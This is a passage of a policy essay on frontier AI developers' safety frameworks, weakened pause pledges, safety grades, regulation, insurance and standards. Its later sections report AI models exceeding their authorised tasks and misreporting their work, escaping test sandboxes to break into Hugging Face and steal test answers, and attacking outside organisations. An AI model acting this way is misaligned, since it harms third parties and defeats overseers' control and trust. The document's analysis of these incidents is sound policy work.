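The study's main weakness is that language models did much of the coding. One of Anthropic's Claude models made the first pass through all 710 commitments. Zhu reviewed 244 of them individually at that stage, accepted the rest after checking a sample of 45, and re-examined 249 after further runs disagreed with some of the codes. Every independent check also used Claude models. Two of them agreed well with Zhu on whether a commitment had become weaker, but their agreement on whether the company had announced the change fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. No second human coded any commitments, and the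 Claude models were coding their own developer's policy along with its rivals'.

Rechecking lowered the strict rate from 67 to 64 percent and the lenient rate from 53 to 30 percent. The share of weakenings hardly changed. It is therefore reasonable to trust the direction of change and treat the strict rate as approximate, but not to rely on the lenient rate.

### Grades from an outside panel

Both studies concern documents, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also considers what companies do, as far as outsiders can tell. For the summer edition, the institute collected evidence on 37 indicators up to June 3, from public sources and a questionnaire that five of the nine companies answered. Seven experts then graded the companies in six areas, including safety frameworks. Each company's overall score is the average of its six grades, on the American scale where an A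 is 4.0.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety framework grade | Published a framework? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C− | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D− | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | No |

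(One sentence in the report gives OpenAI a C+ overall, but its tables give a C, which fits a score just under the 2.3 needed for a C+.)

xAI has published a framework and still ranks below two companies that have not. The reviewers found useful thresholds in it, but no procedure that connected crossing one with a decision about release.

The institute campaigns on AI risk, and one of its indicators is whether a company endorsed a public statement on superintelligence, so its grades partly reflect its priorities. Reviewers also chose how to weight each indicator. These choices can't explain a gap as large as the one between Anthropic and Mistral, but the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba is too small to be meaningful.

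### The retreat from pledges to pause

A pledge to pause is the most commercially damaging promise in a framework for a company to keep, because customers and staff may leave for competitors that carry on. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying release whenever it could not put the required protections in place in time. GovAI, a research group that studies AI governance, treats this commitment as central to the original policy in its analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

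Anthropic loosened the pledge in two steps. In October 2024, it allowed itself to use temporary measures instead if they gave the same level of protection. It still promised to pause training in some cases and to delete a model's weights if it could not secure them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) replaced both promises with an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

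In the July version, the appendix covers three situations:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else with a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The promise lapses if it loses its lead.
- If all competitors with such models have strong protections, Anthropic will match them, and delay until it can.
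- If one competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

Anthropic's commitment to pause does not cover the situation in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. In cases outside the commitment, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. Several companies are close together now, so the gap probably covers the most likely future.

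The last commitment on the list is unusual because Anthropic promises in writing to copy a rival's better safety practice. The promise applies only when Anthropic has strong evidence of what the rival does, and it will often lack that evidence for internal procedures.

Other companies' promises also depend on what their rivals do. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had actually changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause. DeepMind's version 3.0, also from 2025, lets the company consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. Meta's change from "do not release" to release with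 safeguards does not mention competitors, but it also replaced a flat refusal with a judgment.

The Future of Life Institute concludes that all four companies have weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of DeepMind had said they supported a pause in principle, but only if the leading companies in several countries stopped together on terms everyone could verify.

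#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gives three reasons for the change. First, tests were less conclusive than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial took so long that better models were available by the time it finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the protections it would need later might be impossible for one company to provide alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that security good enough to stop the most capable governments was "currently not possible".

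Anthropic also argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Semafor reported that an executive told *TIME* it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Clone makers had a similar reason not to follow IBM to the Micro Channel.

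A hypothetical example shows when this argument works. Suppose a careful developer has a 0.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, and each of two careless rivals has a 3 percent chance. The combined risk is about 6.4 percent. If the careful developer pauses, the combined risk falls to 5.9 percent. But if losing that developer's safety research raised each rival's risk above about 3.25 percent, the pause would slightly increase the combined risk.

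If all three companies are equally risky, at 3 percent each, a pause by one cuts the total risk from 8.7 to 5.9 percent. The risk from each of the other two would have to rise to about 4.5 percent to cancel the benefit. Anthropic's argument is therefore much stronger if it is more careful than its rivals, but every developer is inclined to believe this about itself, and they cannot all be right.

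#### The criticism

The index's reviewers called the changes a "moving goalpost", and one thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". In a comment the Future of Life Institute published with the grades, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the seven reviewers, said that companies now planned to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

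Russell's comment is stronger than the documents support. Anthropic still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections against biological misuse, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* still bars the company from releasing a model at its High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, though OpenAI's leadership can reject its safety group's advice on whether it has. The reviewers have a better point about timing. A pledge to pause matters most when it is hardest to keep, and the companies weakened theirs as that moment approached.

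Anthropic could answer that it would probably have broken the old promise, and that it is better to make a weaker promise honestly. This is a fair defence of the new wording, but it implies that the original pledge offered less protection than it seemed to.

### Imitation or common pressure?

Four leading developers weakened similar promises within about a year and a half. They might have copied each other, as they had copied the original idea, or they might have responded separately to the same competition.

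The order of events suggests that Anthropic did not start the retreat. OpenAI's clause about competitors came ten months before Anthropic's version 3.0, and DeepMind's also came earlier. Anthropic's retreat could have made Meta's easier to defend, but it could not have caused OpenAI's or DeepMind's.

The wording also suggests that the companies decided separately to loosen their promises. Companies that copied the idea of a framework also copied its thresholds, required safeguards and regular tests. The clauses that loosen the promises have much less in common. OpenAI may lower its requirements after a rival's release, DeepMind weighs the added risk, and Anthropic promises to delay only in certain competitive positions. If one company had copied its clause from another, the two would probably be more alike.

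The companies also point to common pressure. Anthropic cites its competitors and the lack of government action. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without regulation. This explanation is convenient for them, but it also matches what the economics would predict.

Developers also weakened some commitments for more innocent reasons. In Zhu's data, 47 of the 57 material changes that Anthropic made to existing commitments in its October 2024 revision weakened them, and no rival yet had a clause about competitors that Anthropic could have copied. In its changelog, Anthropic attributes some of these changes to lessons from experience. For example, its first policy required thorough testing every three months, which left staff too little time to improve the tests, so the company changed the interval to six months.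 This counts as a weakening, but it may have made the testing better.

Developers therefore seem to have retreated from pausing mostly because they faced the same pressure, and partly because of experience. Imitation probably played a smaller role, as each retreat made the next less embarrassing. Large PC makers dropped memory parity in much the same way.

The new clauses could make imitation more important. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies that measure risk relative to competitors could weaken their standards together. If a careless developer released a dangerous model, OpenAI could lower its requirements, and DeepMind could then argue that its own model added little to the risk, without either company breaking its framework. OpenAI has promised to disclose publicly any use of its clause, so at least its own part in such a sequence should be visible.

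G42's framework relies on other organisations in a more useful way. If another organisation has tested a model and found it safely below a threshold, G42 may assume that its own weaker model is below that threshold too. This saves work and is sensible as long as the other organisation tested its model well.

### Safeguards that cost something

Some safeguards spread even as developers weakened their promises. To meet its ASL-3 standard, which it first applied in May 2025, Anthropic built classifiers, separate AI systems that check what users ask and what the model answers. One classifier can block a question about how to make a pathogen more infectious, and another can block a harmful-looking answer even if the question looked harmless. Anthropic reports that some other companies have since introduced similar classifiers against biological weapons.

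A classifier has three advantages over a pause that make it a good candidate for copying: a developer can add it without retraining its main model, outsiders can see that it blocks things, and Anthropic found the cost reasonable.

Two cases from the autumn of 2026 involved a larger sacrifice. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). The model could do more complex work with less human help. On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. Ray (2026) quotes the company's explanation in the title *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

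*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests. One measured whether it stayed within its authorised task, and the other whether it truthfully reported what it had done.

OpenAI gave up a finished product during intense competition, which is evidence against the view that developers will release anything they can sell. Its framework does not seem to have forced the decision, since neither test belongs to the three categories for which the framework sets thresholds: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

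But the failures were also bad for business. A company that lets an AI agent work on its software will be angry if the agent exceeds its instructions and then gives a false account of what it did. This gave OpenAI a commercial reason to fix these faults, which it would not have for a small increase in the risk of a pandemic. The delay was also short, and by November OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*.

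The Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the company had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

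The method suits a model whose weights are public, and Moonshot released its weights on November 4 (Raschka, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). Anyone who downloads such a model can train away its refusals, but adding knowledge that it never learned takes more data and effort. A model that scores 81 percent still contains a great deal of knowledge about hacking, and Moonshot's cut mostly slowed the increase in risk.

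Moonshot is not among the twelve companies with a published framework, so it had made no such promise. It could also expect outsiders to test the result, since they could download the model and run it. Both cases fit the prediction that developers will be strictest about what others can observe. OpenAI's customers would have noticed an agent that ignored its instructions, and anyone can measure how well Kimi hacks.

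## What could force AI developers to meet a common standard

A buyer in 1983 could find out within minutes whether a clone ran Lotus 1-2-3, and could refuse to buy it if it did not. Holding AI developers to a common safety standard likewise requires someone who can check whether a developer meets the standard and withhold something the developer wants if it does not. Governments, large customers, insurers and standards bodies can each do both to some extent.

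| Who | What they can observe | What they can withhold | Are they using this for safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | Documents and incident reports, and in the EU the model itself | Money and access to the market | They have just begun |
| Large customers | How the model behaves in their own work | Orders | Mostly for reliability and data protection |
| Insurers | What the applicant discloses, and past claims | Cover | Rarely |
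| Standards bodies | What a company shows its auditor | A certificate | For procedures more than for models |

### What the laws require

| Law | Whom it covers | Deadline for reporting an incident | Largest penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations | 5 days for a cybersecurity breach, 15 for serious harm (in the Code of Practice) | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
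| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in revenue | 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same developers as in California | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
| China's Interim Measures | Generative AI services open to the Chinese public | Set by general cybersecurity rules | Suspension of the service | August 2023 |

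The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack. A Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, supplies the details. A developer that signs its chapter on safety and security promises to:

- write a safety framework and give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules;
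- test its models for their contribution to biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation;
- let independent evaluators test them too, with some exceptions;
- send the AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on the market.

The Code is voluntary, but a company that refuses to sign it must show the Commission another way of meeting its duties under the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed. When the Code opened for signature in the summer of 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

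SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report the results of its risk assessments whenever it releases a new frontier model. The law presumably covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and explain the change, so some of the unannounced changes Zhu found could break the law if made today.

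Both laws let developers set their own thresholds. Under the Code a developer defines its own levels of acceptable risk, and under SB 53 it writes its own framework. The three very different thresholds for AI research at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could all be legal under both. The laws make promises harder to break without making them easier to compare. They may even encourage vaguer promises, since specific ones are easier to violate.

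New York and Illinois have followed California closely. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that all three states define a "critical safety incident" identically. Illinois also requires a yearly third-party audit, according to a legal commentary on the Chinese news site Huxiu, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). Thorough audits could reveal whether a company follows its internal procedures.

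China's rules come closest to the Lotus test. Before a company offers a chatbot to the Chinese public, it must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. Under a 2024 technical document that became the basis for a later national standard, the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. Companies assemble much of the question bank themselves, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the regulator can keep a failing product off the market. However, most of the 31 risks the document lists concern content, such as political speech, discrimination and breaches of privacy, so a model could pass and still be dangerously good at hacking.

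### The EU's first investigations

On August 2, 2026, the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, The Next Web reported. It can also ask a company to restrict a model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). A regulation that came into force eight days later sets out how developers must provide access and how the Commission chooses outside experts (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). A panel of independent scientists can also decide by majority vote to prompt the Commission to act.

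The AI Office has few people to use these powers. The Next Web counted 36 in the unit responsible, and in June Pisonero Hernández of Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The first requests for information went to more than 30 companies, so the unit has about one person per company.

The incidents that led to the likely investigations happened during testing. In July, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems. It had turned off the classifiers that normally block such attacks and put the models in a sandbox without internet access. According to Arnold and Llerena, the models found an unknown software flaw, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Anthropic then disclosed that a Claude model had attacked three outside organisations during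 testing, and in September Google reported a similar incident with Gemini.

OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office some documents. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. It asked, among other things, whether the companies ran their models in environments the models could not escape.

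Stanciuc (2026) reported on December 6, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that formal investigations of both companies could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January. The European Commission confirmed only that it had asked for information and was assessing the replies.

### Does the law cover a model that is still in testing?

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development on models that are not yet on the market. It does not exempt real-world testing, but MLex (2026) points out that it is unclear how this applies to a model that escapes from a supposedly closed test. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same question about the two companies' cases.

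Lawyers and researchers disagree about whether the EU AI Act required OpenAI to report the breach involving Hugging Face. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the breach probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI did have to report it, but that future incidents might not have to be reported. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model is exempt because they keep it in-house. The Commission told Soares that a developer's duties last from the start of a model's main training run until the model is retired.

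The Commission's reading makes sense for a model that its developer later sells, because the testing is part of that model's history, but it is harder to defend for a model that never goes on sale. OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model it never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around putting things on the market.

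Under the narrow reading, the most capable models could be the least regulated, because developers use them internally before anyone else can. Companies would also have a reason to keep a worrying model in-house for longer. The wide reading might lead developers to run fewer of the risky tests that show them what a model can do.

The American laws have a similar gap. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth applies when a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the Hugging Face breach met all these conditions. A government would usually need a report to find out whether they had been met, so it makes little sense to require proof of them before anyone has to report.

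Voluntary reporting has partly filled the gap. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach and later filed a report on agents that had taken over a German wiki, although nobody had shown any measurable harm. But Soares says OpenAI failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service.

### When compliance pays

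A company that cares only about money will comply with a rule when

q·F + B > c

where q is the chance that a regulator catches and punishes a violation, F is the penalty, B is the commercial benefit of complying and c is the cost. For a clone maker deciding whether to match the PC, F was zero, but B was most of the value of the business. The limits on radio interference worked through q·F, and Secure Boot worked through B, because PC makers wanted Microsoft's logo.

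The EU can fine an AI developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a hypothetical large developer with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine is €1.2 billion. For a small one with a turnover of €200 million, 3% is €6 million, so the maximum is €15 million. The costs and benefits below are invented.

| Rule | Cost (c) | Benefit (B) | Maximum fine (F) | Chance of punishment needed (q) |
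|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer must test and report | €60 million | €10 million | €1,200 million | 4% |
| Large developer must delay a model by two months | €900 million | €10 million | €1,200 million | 74% |
| Small developer must test and report | €20 million | €2 million | €15 million | 120%, which is impossible |

The fine is easily large enough to make a big company run tests and write reports, even if the AI Office catches few violations, but it is probably too small to make the company hold back a valuable model. The small developer would save money by ignoring the rule even if punishment were certain. In California, a single $1 million penalty would not outweigh a cost of this size for any developer, so SB 53 has to rely on penalties for repeated violations, bad publicity and companies' willingness to obey the law.

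These figures overstate the EU's power to force compliance, because they assume the maximum fine, which regulators seldom impose. If the large developer expected a tenth of the maximum, the chance of punishment needed to make testing and reporting worthwhile would rise from 4 to 42 percent. Punishment also depends on several steps. If the AI Office had a 30 percent chance of discovering a violation and a 50 percent chance of then showing that the Act applied, q, the chance of punishment, would be 15 percent.

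The condition leaves out regulators' power to withdraw a model from the EU market, which could cost a developer more than a fine. If the large developer earned a fifth of its turnover in the EU, three months without sales there would cost it €2 billion. The condition also leaves out executives who would obey the law even at a loss, or who fear causing a disaster more than they fear the AI Office. Even when a company complies, how safe that makes it depends on how good the rule is.

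The biggest omission from this calculation is what rivals do. Most of the €900 million cost of delay comes from customers who would switch to a competitor. If the law made every competitor wait, the cost might fall to €200 million, and a 16 percent chance of punishment would be enough to deter a company from breaking the rule. A common rule can therefore be much easier to enforce than the same rule applied to one company. This is also why several developers said they would support a pause only if everyone stopped together.

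### Do different laws pull developers together?

Western laws mostly push developers toward the same practices for incident reports and safety frameworks. A developer that prepares to report every serious incident within New York's 72-hour deadline will also meet the EU's five-day deadline and California's 15-day one. It can also save money by writing a single framework that satisfies both the Code and SB 53. METR already refers to both in its comparison of the companies' policies.

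The strictest rule can spread this way only when it is cheap to follow everywhere and does not conflict with other rules. A company may well use one reporting procedure worldwide, but it could restrict a risky model in Europe and keep selling it elsewhere. China's tests of political content are even less likely to spread. A developer that sells in both China and Europe can train separate versions of its product, and European regulators will learn little about biological weapons risks from the work it does to pass the Chinese test.

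Freely downloadable models are another obstacle. CEPS (2026), a research institute in Brussels, argues that DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen are effectively beyond the reach of European enforcement. After DeepSeek's model came out in January 2025, authorities in 13 jurisdictions opened investigations. Italy banned the app within 72 hours, but anyone could still download the weights. The AI Act applies to foreign companies that put models on the EU market, but in practice the EU can't easily collect a fine from a company with no European business or recall a file that thousands of people have copied. The EU has more influence over a Chinese developer that wants European companies as paying customers.

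Britain has so far relied on AI developers to cooperate voluntarily. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release, but note that it cannot compel a company to share a model. A developer that dislikes UK AISI's findings can therefore stop sharing models with it. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the inability to compel access among ten gaps in British regulation, along with the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims and the lack of any power to stop a dangerous model.

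### Large customers

A bank that buys access to a model can test it on the bank's own work and write conditions into the contract, such as the right to see audit reports or be told about security breaches. It can also buy from another developer. These options give developers a strong reason to fix faults the bank would notice, like those that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

But the bank has little reason to pay for protection against a pandemic. If a model helps a stranger make a pathogen, the bank suffers no more than anyone else, but it would pay the whole cost of insisting on a safer model. PC owners had just as little reason to pay for radio shielding. In the compliance condition, customers add a lot to B for reliability but almost nothing for the most severe risks.

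Governments are the customers most likely to care about severe risks, since they are responsible for everyone who would suffer. They could refuse to buy any model that lacks results from a common set of tests. But they can also press developers to loosen their safeguards. In early 2026, the US Defense Department moved to drop Anthropic as a supplier after the company refused to lift its ban on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

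Cloud companies might be better placed than ordinary customers to force developers to meet a common standard. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell other developers' models alongside their own, and many businesses buy their AI through these services. A cloud company could require a standard set of safety tests before it listed a model, much as Microsoft required Secure Boot. A developer that refused would lose a lot of sales. But all three also make models and have invested in other developers, so rivals might suspect them of choosing tests that favoured their own interests.

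### Insurers

Insurers have sometimes created safety standards themselves. American fire insurers supported Underwriters Laboratories, founded in 1894, because faulty electrical equipment was burning down buildings they insured. They had paid for many fires, so they could estimate how much a safer product would save. The Hartford could likewise insure Phoenix's BIOS because Phoenix had records of how its programmers had worked.

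Insurers have few past claims involving frontier AI to learn from, and one fault could affect thousands of customers on the same day. In response, several large American insurers asked state regulators in late 2025 for permission to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies. By contrast, a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offers cover to companies whose AI agents pass its tests. Its customers seem to be mostly businesses that build products with AI, not frontier developers.

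Insurance is also poorly suited to very large disasters, because a policy pays only up to a limit. Suppose a safeguard cuts the yearly chance of a €100 billion disaster from 0.1 to 0.05 percent. It would save society an average of €50 million a year, but an insurer that would pay at most €500 million would save only €250,000 a year, and so could not offer the developer much of a discount. Insurers could do more about smaller, more frequent harms, such as an agent deleting a customer's files. A government could require much higher cover, as the United States does for nuclear plants, but someone would have to be willing to sell it.

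### Standards bodies

A standards body brings companies, academics and others together to agree on a specification that anyone may adopt. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) make the strongest case for using such bodies to govern AI. They call private standards a "second-best" approach and argue that critics should compare it with actual regulation, not with an ideal that no government could achieve.

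Their comparison is partly convincing. Committees can draw on technical experts, revise a standard faster than a parliament can amend a law, and write rules for many countries at once. Rival standards can also compete, so the industry learns which ones work. The AI Act's difficulty with unreleased models supports their point about speed. Its drafters designed it around products on sale, but the most serious incidents came from models in testing.

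Mueller and Yoo admit that private standards are not binding and that large companies may capture the standards committees. They think good institutional design and government support can manage both problems. But the successes they cite include the internet and mobile phone networks, where a company that ignored the standard would have failed commercially. A phone can't make calls unless it follows the network's standard, whereas an AI model still works well if its developer skips a biological safety test. Nvidia's CUDA software for AI chips, their example of a standard that one company created on its own, also spread because other programs depended on it.

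Some protective standards spread for reasons other than compatibility. Shops follow the payment card industry's security rules because card companies can fine them or stop them from accepting cards. Because this is a private standard backed by powerful companies, it supports Mueller and Yoo on who should write the rules, but not on whether ordinary market forces would be enough to spread them.

Existing AI standards also tend to cover management more than models. ISO/IEC 42001, for which Anthropic announced certification in January 2025, requires a company to have procedures for managing AI risks but does not set a score that a model must reach. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, covers testing for dangerous abilities. It describes practice across the field rather than at any single company, so an outsider could not use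 it to check whether a particular developer had tested its model properly.

#### Which standards companies welcome

*Crafting an AI Compass* (Canayaz and Wang, 2024) provides some evidence that companies respond differently to technical and protective standards. Canayaz and Wang collected AI standards published by international committees, sorted them by subject and estimated how each kind affected investment. A simple correlation would have been misleading because an AI boom could produce both more standards and more investment.

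Canayaz and Wang needed something that changed the number of AI standards without directly changing how much companies invested, and they chose the rotation of temporary seats on the UN Security Council. Earlier research had found that countries receive more aid from the Council's permanent members while holding a temporary seat, possibly in return for support. Canayaz and Wang found that the rotation also changed how many AI standards came from committees led by permanent members, which they attribute to changes in how many countries on those committees were sympathetic to the leader. They then measured how investment responded to only the changes in the number of standards that came from the rotation.

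Overall, technical standards encouraged companies to invest, while frameworks for privacy and the effects of AI on society discouraged it. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely something varies) in machine learning standards raised capital spending by 0.22 standard deviations. The same increase in privacy standards cut research and development spending by 0.61 standard deviations, which would be $61 million if one standard deviation of that spending were $100 million.

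This fits the history of the PC, where a common bus created business for card makers and parity checking only added to the price. But the study's method works only if a Security Council seat affects companies solely through standards, and the aid and diplomacy that come with a seat might also affect them. The study covers companies in general, not frontier developers. It includes AI safety as a category, but Canayaz and Wang do not single out its effects, so the large figure for privacy may not apply to tests for dangerous abilities. Lower investment is not always bad either, since some of the dropped projects may have been harmful. The study is modest evidence that protective standards have a real cost and that companies will adopt them less eagerly than technical ones.

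#### The British proposal

On October 12, 2026, UK AISI proposed to develop technical best practice for frontier developers. It wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress in AI had outpaced several ways of managing its risks, and that some of the risks now appeared while companies were still developing a model. UK AISI plans to work out the practices with developers and hopes they will later inform formal standards, but it is "not seeking to mandate requirements".

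UK AISI disclosed that AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its routine hacking tests. It has since tightened the security of its test environment. A developer might be more willing to discuss its failures with an institute that has disclosed one of its own than with a regulator that can fine it.

The proposal could produce a standard more useful than another set of principles. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed ten "Dumfries House Principles" for responsible AI in early December, after negotiating them in about two months. Mueller and Yoo distinguish principles from standards because principles do not explain how to build or test anything. A standard for containment could specify, for example, how to cut a test environment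 off from the internet, who watches the agents and how quickly someone must be able to stop them.

Developers would probably adopt parts of a containment standard voluntarily, because an escaped agent is embarrassing and can bring lawsuits. They would have less reason to adopt the parts that slow down research. Existing laws could give a finished standard more weight without a new British statute. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they use national and international standards, and the EU's AI Office could treat a developer that ignored a widely accepted containment standard as having failed to reduce its risks.
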